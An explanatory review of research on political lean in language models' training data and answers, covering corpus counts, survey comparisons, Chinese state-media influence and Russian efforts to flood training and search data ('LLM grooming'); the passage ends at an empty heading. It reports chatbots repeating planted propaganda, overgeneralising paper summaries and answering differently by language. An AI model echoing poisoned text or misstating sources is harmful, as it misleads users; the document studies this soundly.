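In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) counted political opinions in the training data of three model families. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the models' corpora don't overlap, so a shared dataset couldn't explain a shared political lean. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out code and mathematics collections and removed non-English documents.

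Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" included documents with no politics and political documents with no clear slant. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
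|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training sets contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text leans further left. The counts don't show whether developers intended this.

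The classifier makes many mistakes. The researchers tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the table may understate the lean. It also assigned a side to 14 per cent of the neutral articles. It did better on 145 slanted documents from OLMo's training data, finding 81 per cent of those on the left and 89 per cent on the right, but this test included no neutral documents. About 94 per cent of the Dolma 3 sample was neutral, so if the classifier wrongly assigned a side to just 2 per cent of neutral documents, these mistakes would make up nearly a third of everything it labelled as left or right.

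The researchers also checked which news site each slanted document came from, using a list of 94 major American sites. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning sites supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the documents that matched the list. This adds little, because 74 of the 94 sites, or 79 per cent, counted as left-leaning. The check also isn't fully independent of the classifier, because the researchers applied it only to documents that the classifier had already labelled as left or right.

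### Comparing the documents with the models

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, environmental protection and free markets. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers calculated a stance score:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. A score of 1 would mean that every document that took a position supported the policy. Some of these judgements are hard even for people. Two human annotators agreed closely on environmental protection but only moderately on restrictive financial policy, such as budget cuts.

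The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One statement was that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Each statement appeared in six wordings with twelve instructions, and the models answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

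The models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training documents, averaging 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. The base version of OLMo 3 already had correlations of 0.92 with its pretraining corpus and 0.91 with its midtraining data. After the model was trained on sample answers, its correlation with those answers was 0.96. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to have created OLMo 3's political lean, though it may have strengthened it.

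### Does each model follow its own corpus?

Each of the seven correlations rests on only eight issues, so even Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. The other five pairings all involve versions of OLMo 3, so they aren't independent confirmations. The eight issues aren't independent either, because writers who favour a larger welfare state often also favour stronger environmental protection.

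The corpora are also too similar for the study to show that each model follows its own. Across the eight issues, the stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in RefinedWeb, its own corpus. Given these two figures, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, on which it was not trained, must be at least 0.83. A much more informative test would use corpora whose stances differ, or change the political content of one corpus and train a model on each version.

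The four pretraining and midtraining datasets lean the same way on every issue, although their developers selected text differently. The two least curated, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have more left-leaning documents per right-leaning one than OLMo 3's datasets do. This is evidence against the idea that quality filters caused the lean, but it is weak because the datasets also draw on different sources and the study includes no count of opinions in the unfiltered crawl.

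Models may not simply reproduce the proportions in their data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes training small models on political tweets, then using their output to train the next generation of models. Over the generations, the generated tweets became more neutral, and their average position tended to shift left. Matching the proportions in the data would not explain a drift in a consistent direction.

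Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about norms, because the left–right scale measures people's opinions and not how they support them. An article that defends a minimum wage with employment data and one that defends it by insulting economists would both count as left-leaning. The count also leaves out many documents that could teach a model scientific norms. Studies of cancer biomarkers, for example, were one of the largest topics among the neutral documents, and in them researchers describe their methods and report uncertainty without taking a political side.

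### Comparing models with the public

Before researchers could measure opinion in training data on this scale, they compared models with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from American surveys into a test called OpinionQA. They gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with how the American public and 60 groups within it had responded.

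The measure takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone surveyed chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second option scores 0.67, and one that always chooses the fourth scores 0. The models' overall agreement with the public was about as low as the agreement between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

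The models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had trained further with human feedback matched public opinion less well than base models did, and their answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. One of these models gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent. These results seem to give post-training a larger role than Ceron and colleagues do, but the two studies tested different generations of models with different questions. Both findings could be true if the training text determines which way a model leans and post-training makes it lean further.

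In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models with both documents and people on 32 United States Supreme Court cases. At least 1,500 survey respondents gave their view on each case. The researchers searched five public corpora for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight assistants about the same cases.

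The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the opinions in their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with those of the public. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the model's answers. Llama 3 70B matched Democrats nearly as well as it matched a corpus approximating its training data, and the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with OLMo's corpus, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. This again suggests that models match a lean common to many English-language corpora, not only the lean of their own.

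A model could match its training documents and still differ from the public, as one of the cases shows. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the court sided with religious groups against limits on gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the survey, 53.6 per cent of people agreed with the decision, including 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats. Suppose a corpus contains 200 documents that take a position on the case, and only 70 support the decision because most people who agreed with it never wrote about it. A model that matched these documents would agree with the court 35 per cent of the time, about 19 points below the public and 6 points above Democrats, even if nobody had selected the documents by party. If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would disagree with the court every time, which is more extreme than any group in the survey.

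More recent work has made researchers more cautious about surveying models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested eleven models on political questions from the World Values Survey, using 30 variations of the prompt. The assistants leaned considerably to the left, but the results depended on the wording, and the popular Political Compass test exaggerated the lean of some models. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used Germany's official voting advice tool and found that larger models agreed more with left-wing parties. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), reviewing this research, notes that asking a model to answer as a member of a group brings its answers closer to that group's, but a difference remains.

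A single political label also describes people poorly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites classic research in which fewer than 20 per cent of voters held ideologically consistent views. Santurkar and colleagues found that models were also inconsistent, since even the generally liberal ones expressed conservative views on religion.

A model that expresses unrepresentative opinions may still be able to predict what the public thinks. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents. The profiles included details such as age, education, region and income, but not views on political issues. For each person, the models estimated the probability of voting and of choosing each party. The summed estimates came close to the official results of the 2021 election.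 Those results could have been in the training data, so the researchers also asked the models for them directly, without any profiles, to measure how well the models could already reproduce them.

A model can match the total without representing individual voters accurately. Earlier work that Neruda and colleagues cite found that simulated respondents vary much less than real people. But if a model can estimate how different people vote, we can't tell from its default answer which opinion it has learned is most common. To test whether a model repeats prevailing opinion, an experimenter should ask it separately what most people think, what specialists think, and which answer is right.

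### Does training for truthfulness shift political opinions?

A model may lean left because it copies left-leaning documents, or because it follows evidence to conclusions that the left accepts more often. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions both possibilities, noting that training text reflects expert consensus as well as liberal opinion. On climate change, either process would produce much the same answer.

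In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model to recognise true statements changes its political preferences. They used reward models, which score answers during post-training so that an assistant can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Starting from three Pythia base models of different sizes, they trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets separately: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims drawn from Wikipedia, and obvious facts and falsehoods. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

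The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Political content in the training sets can't easily explain this, because the researchers had removed the small amount they found, including 35 science questions about climate change. They also trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. Its results suggested that style might explain the lean for the obvious facts, but not for the other three sets. Such a model could still miss cues such as answer length, which is known to help identify true answers in TruthfulQA.

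The effect was small. In the statistical analysis, the general preference for left-leaning statements was 0.05 points of reward, compared with 0.52 points in ordinary reward models, which learn from human preferences. The two kinds of model may not score on the same scale, however. Training for truthfulness may therefore account for only a small part of the lean that people find in finished assistants.

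In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless has to lean left. An honest model accepts expert consensus on climate change and vaccines, which the far right rejects more often. A harmless model prioritises avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which liberals tend to emphasise, while developers' guidelines contain little about loyalty, authority or sanctity. He thinks treating the resulting lean as a defect is a mistake.

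His point about disputed facts is sound. A model that gave equal weight to both sides of a settled scientific question would look more neutral but be less accurate. But the results by topic count against honesty as the explanation for the lean on other questions. If deference to experts caused the lean in the reward models trained on truth, it should have been especially clear on climate change, yet the additional lean there was close to zero. The models preferred the right on taxes and the death penalty. Their strongest preference for the left was on labour unions, where evidence about the effect on wages can't settle how much power workers ought to have.

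Hagendorff also attributes models' left lean to post-training and doubts that they simply absorb it from internet text. This is hard to defend as a general claim, because the OLMo 3 base model takes left-leaning stances before any post-training. His argument about harmlessness might still explain why post-training strengthens the lean.

Truthfulness and political opinion may also be linked inside the model for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Yoon Kim, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", in which different properties are hard to separate. If a model is like a cast of authors, and the most reliable authors in its corpus also tend to lean left, training it on true statements could move it towards those authors and their opinions, including those about unions. Nobody has shown that this happened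 in the reward models.

Researchers could test these explanations by sorting the political statements by whether evidence could settle them. If respect for evidence causes the lean, the lean should appear mainly in the factual statements. If truthful training moves the model towards a type of author, the lean should also appear in statements purely about values. Another test would train a reward model only on truths that people on the left are more likely to deny. A model that had learned to associate truth with left-leaning authors might still move left after this training.

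## State-controlled media and answers in different languages

Where the press is free, the political lean of a corpus comes from the choices of many separate writers and editors. A government that controls the press can delete what it dislikes and tell thousands of newspapers what to print. Its choices may influence any model trained on the country's text, including models from foreign companies that the government doesn't regulate.

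Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers call news text that a government scripts or curates *state-coordinated media*. They avoid "propaganda" because people also use that word to attack media they oppose.

### Official phrases on the Chinese web

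Waight and colleagues began with two collections of state-coordinated text. One contained 530,694 party and commercial newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and shows users approved news.

They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. To check this method, two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other judged that 95 per cent had.

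About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly this rate. Among documents that mentioned a political leader or institution, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on which one. When the researchers ran the same test with articles from Chinese-language Wikipedia, only 0.13 per cent of the corpus matched.

Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official text, and some may have quoted it critically, so a matching page isn't necessarily pro-government. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Official wording has evidently spread across the ordinary Chinese web, which makes it hard to filter out. A blocklist of government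 sites would miss most of these pages, and a filter for near-duplicate documents would miss pages that copy only a paragraph.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word. That rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers.

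One model exactly completed a phrase about enhancing the "Four Consciousnesses" and achieving the "Two Upholds", both Communist Party slogans. A model is very unlikely to write this without having seen it, but it could have learned the slogans from a foreign study of Chinese politics, so the completion is weak evidence that it saw any scripted article. The researchers therefore also tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. They report that the models could reproduce some of these too.

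### Further training on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They continued pretraining three copies, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. The first copy was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and the third on web pages from CulturaX that contained no state-coordinated text. All three then went through the same short post-training, almost entirely in English.

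The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answers were more favourable to China than those of the original Llama 2, which had received the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have rated each copy's answers more favourable about half the time. After the first copy had trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80 per cent. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

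The unscripted news is the most informative comparison. It covered similar events and also came from state-controlled media, so neither the subject nor the Chinese language can explain why scripted news had a larger effect. Scripted articles may praise the government more or repeat the same wording more often, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

The table summarises the answers to two of the questions after training on 64,000 documents.

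| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government concentrates power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
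| Other web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system with free voting |

The answers about autocracy fit the overall result well. The answers about elections fit less well, because the model trained on other web pages was more flattering than the one trained on unscripted news. It also described a multi-party system, although the Communist Party tolerates no opposition. Single answers vary a lot, so the result across all 144 questions is much better evidence.

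Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat weaker in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, so the influence may spread partly through shared tokens. Answers to English questions also changed, but less.

An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda was bound to change, whereas companies train their models on a mixture in which official text is rare and appears alongside neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues replied that official text isn't rare in Chinese documents about leaders and institutions, but they agreed that the experiment is only suggestive. They also point out that models tend to retain recent training better, and the scripted news came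 near the end of training in this experiment.

Post-training in Chinese might reduce the effect in real products. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the difference between the original model and the further-trained ones shrank. They also repeated the work with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and the results supported the main conclusions.

### The same question in Chinese and English

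If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, because their answers to Chinese questions depend more on Chinese training text. An ideal predictor would do the same, since a question in Chinese most resembles text from the Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues registered their plan for this test in advance. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether a legislature is a "rubber stamp", and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time for the 70 questions about China, and 52.8 per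 cent of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries.

The researchers repeated the test on four models with similar questions, using language models as judges. Answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. For both companies, the more capable model showed this difference more often. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from Chinese state media that defend friendly governments.

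The developer can matter more than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer works under Chinese rules, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did for 99 per cent of the prompts, in both English and Chinese.

The commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese when the questions came from real people. The researchers took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from Chinese conversations in WildChat, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. People who donate their conversations to WildChat may not be typical users, but including questions from the other two sites reduces this concern.

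Only 30 per cent of a sample of political requests in WildChat were for information or opinions. Half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a document for work. A slant in the model's answers could therefore end up in text that other people read without knowing a chatbot wrote it. If somebody publishes that text online, later models may learn from it too.

### Thirty-seven countries

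China might be unusual, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, including Finland and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their official language. The national media in such a country probably supply much of a model's training text about national politics in that language. The researchers asked the same four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language. They measured press freedom with an index from Reporters Without Borders.

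The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to answer questions about its government in the national language. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The researchers suggest that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news.

This pattern held in most of their checks, including when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language and when they used other measures of press freedom. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for three of the four models. It was specific to questions about the country itself and did not appear in the same way for questions about China or the United States. The differences were much smaller for questions about political leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging particular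 people.

The four models are now old, but Waight and colleagues say the results held when they repeated the tests of memorised phrases, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication. They reported the replication on their website rather than in the article, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

### Could something else explain the difference?

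Models in this study did not flatter the freest countries in those countries' own languages, as they should have if they had simply learned from people writing warmly about their own country. It is harder to separate the effect of government scripts from the other ways an authoritarian government shapes public writing. Censors delete criticism and journalists avoid publishing it, so text from such a country would probably favour the government even if no official had ever written a newspaper article.

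Countries with less press freedom also differ from others in wealth, education and how much text their people put online, so a correlation across 37 countries can't rule out all of these differences as causes. The Llama experiment is important because the researchers controlled each model's training text, but it covers only Chinese and only small models.

Translation could distort the comparison, since translating an answer may change its tone and a political term in the question may sound harsher in one language than in another. The research assistants saw almost no overall difference for questions about other countries, which makes a general fault in translation unlikely. However, the study cannot rule out that a term such as "autocracy" carries different associations specifically when applied to China.

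Language models judged most of the answers, and each judge came from the same company as the model it judged. When GPT-4o judged Claude's answers instead, the results were similar. The researchers also corrected the Chinese–English results using a sample of human judgements, and the estimates hardly changed. A similar check by speakers of the languages involved would improve the 37-country study. For the Claude models, the pattern was weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language rather than in English.

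The judges' comparisons show that the language of the question changes how favourably a model describes a government. The judges didn't assess accuracy, though, and English text has its own slant, so a more favourable answer in Chinese could sometimes be the fairer one.

Nobody outside the companies knows what text the commercial models were trained on, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Developers may have used less post-training in Chinese, leaving more of the base model's habits in place. In that case the slant would still come from the corpus, but it would not if it came from differences in the post-training examples themselves. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all of them together. This seems right for China, where they found official text in an open corpus, traces of it in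 commercial models and a causal effect in an experiment. For the other countries, the evidence is mainly the correlation.

The referee also called the findings unsurprising, saying that everyone knows models reproduce biases in their training data. Waight and colleagues replied that the outcome was not obvious, because models use many of the same parameters for all languages and post-training in one language can change behaviour in others. The developers' efforts to instil their own values could therefore have removed the slant, but in these tests they did not.

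### The same route for vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues propose three conditions under which an institution will influence models most. It must produce a large amount of a particular kind of content, and it must phrase its main ideas consistently. The language it publishes in should also be rare in the training data and used mostly in the institution's own country. These conditions don't require the institution to be dishonest or authoritarian.

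The researchers used childhood vaccination schedules to test whether other institutions can have this influence. Health authorities publish these schedules in fixed wording, and others copy them widely. The researchers collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for that dose, without naming the country.

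Regardless of language, the most common answer was the age in the American schedule. Claude Opus gave it 64.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 77.8 per cent. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. Where the official age differed, Claude Opus still gave the American one in 50.8 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 68.8 per cent.

To detect any influence from national authorities, the researchers looked only at the 487 recommendations that differed from the American ones. They estimated that GPT-4o gave the correct national age 8 per cent of the time for a country that is home to 60 per cent of its language's speakers, and 16.8 per cent of the time for a country with 98 per cent. The probability rose with the country's share of speakers, as the theory predicts. Sometimes a model mentioned the country's health ministry without being asked for a source.

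Yet the answers usually followed the American authority rather than the national one. Even at 98 per cent, GPT-4o's answer was wrong about five times out of six. The volume of text in the whole corpus evidently mattered more than the language of the question. A parent who relied on such an answer could have a child vaccinated at the wrong age for their country's programme.

The vaccine case also shows that a model may have good reason to answer differently in different languages. Someone who asks about vaccination in Finnish probably wants the Finnish schedule, but whether China is an autocracy doesn't depend on the language of the question.

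### When agreement is not evidence

A health authority normally sets a vaccine schedule by having experts review trials and disease records, whereas newspapers print a scripted news article because an official ordered them to. This difference matters to the norms of science and democracy, but both procedures can produce large amounts of uniform text, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting either.

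Uniform wording gives official text the same advantage that coherent errors had over scattered ones in Krestnikov's experiments. If 24 per cent of the documents about a leader contain the same official verdict and the rest are split evenly among ten other verdicts, the official one is more than three times as common as any other.

A reader who cared about evidence would ask why the documents agree. Suppose an independent newspaper has a 0.8 probability of praising a policy that worked and a 0.4 probability of praising one that failed. Its praise then doubles the odds that the policy worked, and praise from five such newspapers judging separately multiplies the odds by 32. Newspapers under a government directive would print the same praise whether or not the policy had worked, so praise from even a thousand of them leaves the odds unchanged.

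A model that had absorbed this standard would give little weight to praise from writers who were not free to say anything else. It might still call a policy successful, but only because of other evidence. In the Llama experiment, scripted news moved the answers further than unscripted news on the same subjects, which is the opposite of what this standard requires. This is only modest evidence against absorption, because the researchers measured how favourable the answers were, and the training documents didn't necessarily reveal that they followed a script. A human reader who didn't know about the scripts might also have been misled.

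The difference between Chinese and English answers is harder to excuse in the same way, because the same model was trained on both bodies of text. A model that followed Merton's norm of universalism would compare the two accounts and give the same conclusion in either language, though it could still adapt its tone and examples to the reader. A test of this would need to compare the factual claims in the paired answers as well as how favourable they are.

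None of the six studies included a question about whether a controlled press is a reliable source. A model might explain very well why readers should distrust scripted news, yet fail to follow that norm by repeating such news when asked about the government that scripted it.

### Propaganda written for machines

The influence of Chinese state media on foreign models was probably unintended, at least so far. Several groups suspect that Russian propagandists are now trying to influence foreign models deliberately, and point to the Pravda network, a large collection of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and other sources instead of writing its own. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the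 network's sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much text for so few readers makes it plausible that the intended audience is automated.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" wrote cautiously of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of their answers.

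A chatbot that repeats a false story may have learned it in training or found it in a web search while preparing its answer. NewsGuard accused the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning search results, but the headline of Meduza's article refers to training data. A developer can block a website from search results immediately, whereas removing what a model has already learned may require expensive retraining.

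In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of successful grooming in a small test of popular chatbots. They attribute most references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If the only pages about an invented scandal come from the people who invented it, a search will find those pages. Lawfare describes both processes and notes that chatbots also pick up false stories that nobody aimed at AI but that have spread through many fringe outlets. The two explanations can overlap, because a propagandist can invent a story to fill a void.

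*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies influence operations, examined training data more directly. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English site and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so this is still a small share. DFRLab says the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. The count is far from enough to show this, although a small number of pages could matter on a topic that few other pages discuss.

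DFRLab also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them from memory. It reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, including false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. This is good evidence that the model was trained on the article, but it doesn't show whether the model would repeat the claims when asked about the laboratories.

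DFRLab found no trace of some other propaganda in the model. It could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising their wording. Common Crawl missed most articles from Glassbridge, a network of firms that spreads Chinese state media, because their text loads only when a browser runs a script, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. Some press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese television documentary.

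DFRLab could not test whether any model has learned from the Pravda network itself. Most of the network's pages appeared after December 2023, when the training text of this Llama model ends, and few developers release newer base models of that size. A better test would take false stories that appeared only on the network's sites and compare base models trained before and after the stories were published, with web search switched off. If only the newer models repeated the stories, the propaganda would have reached them through training.

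## Tests of scientific and scholarly norms

A model that repeats a false story may have no better information. Most tests of scientific norms rule out this explanation by giving the model a paper or dataset and checking what it does with it. Nearly all of them use finished assistants, so a failure could come from the corpus or from post-training. If scientists often make the same mistake in print, the model may have learned it from their papers. Post-training or plain incompetence is a likelier cause of mistakes that scientists rarely publish.

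### Recognising neutral writing and false beliefs

Wikipedia requires its articles to be neutral, and it publishes both the policy and the edits in which volunteers enforce it. A model trained on web text has probably seen plenty of both. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) tested whether models could recognise breaches of the policy. On a balanced set of biased and neutral edits, the models were right 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Some models called too many edits biased and others too few.

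The models were better at rewriting biased passages. They removed 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also changed much that the editors had left alone. Paid online raters mostly judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' versions. The models had evidently learned what sounds neutral to the public better than what Wikipedia's editors would change. The editors, who are volunteers, disagree with one another and overlook some biased sentences, so the 64 per cent may understate how well the models understood the policy.

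Scholars also need to report beliefs without endorsing them. A historian can write that Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things, without claiming that it exists. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user says he believes a false claim, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, even though the claim is false.

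The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tests 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true, but 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

Ignorance of the facts can't explain this failure, because the newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. The models also had the concept of a false belief, since the newer ones were right about 95 per cent of the time when the belief was somebody else's.

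A false statement from the user probably triggers a correction, even when the user asked about something else. Scientists rarely make the mistake of correcting such statements in print, whereas developers train assistants to correct misinformation. Post-training is therefore the more plausible source of this behavior, though only a comparison with the base models could confirm it.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

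A model follows the norm of careful assertion if its summary of a paper claims no more than the paper does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping a qualifier, so that a finding about certain patients becomes one about all patients; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

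For example, according to one abstract, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin among patients who had hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. It left out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period, and changed the past tense to the present.

The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, that make at least one broad claim of this kind.

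| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. The request may make a model sound more authoritative, like textbooks and guidelines, which state results in the present tense.

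Scientists overgeneralize too. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, which included other sciences, 108 contained a broad claim. But the models' summaries were broader than the papers. Medical experts had summarized 100 of the full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the experts'.

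The models may overgeneralize because they learned from press releases and news stories, which the study didn't examine. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that post-training may also contribute, because human raters may prefer confident answers that apply to many people. Claude's low rates show that overgeneralizing is avoidable.

The test is strict, since it counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as making a broader claim, even if few readers would notice. The researchers didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so the figures describe models that developers have since replaced.

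### Judging sources and retracted papers

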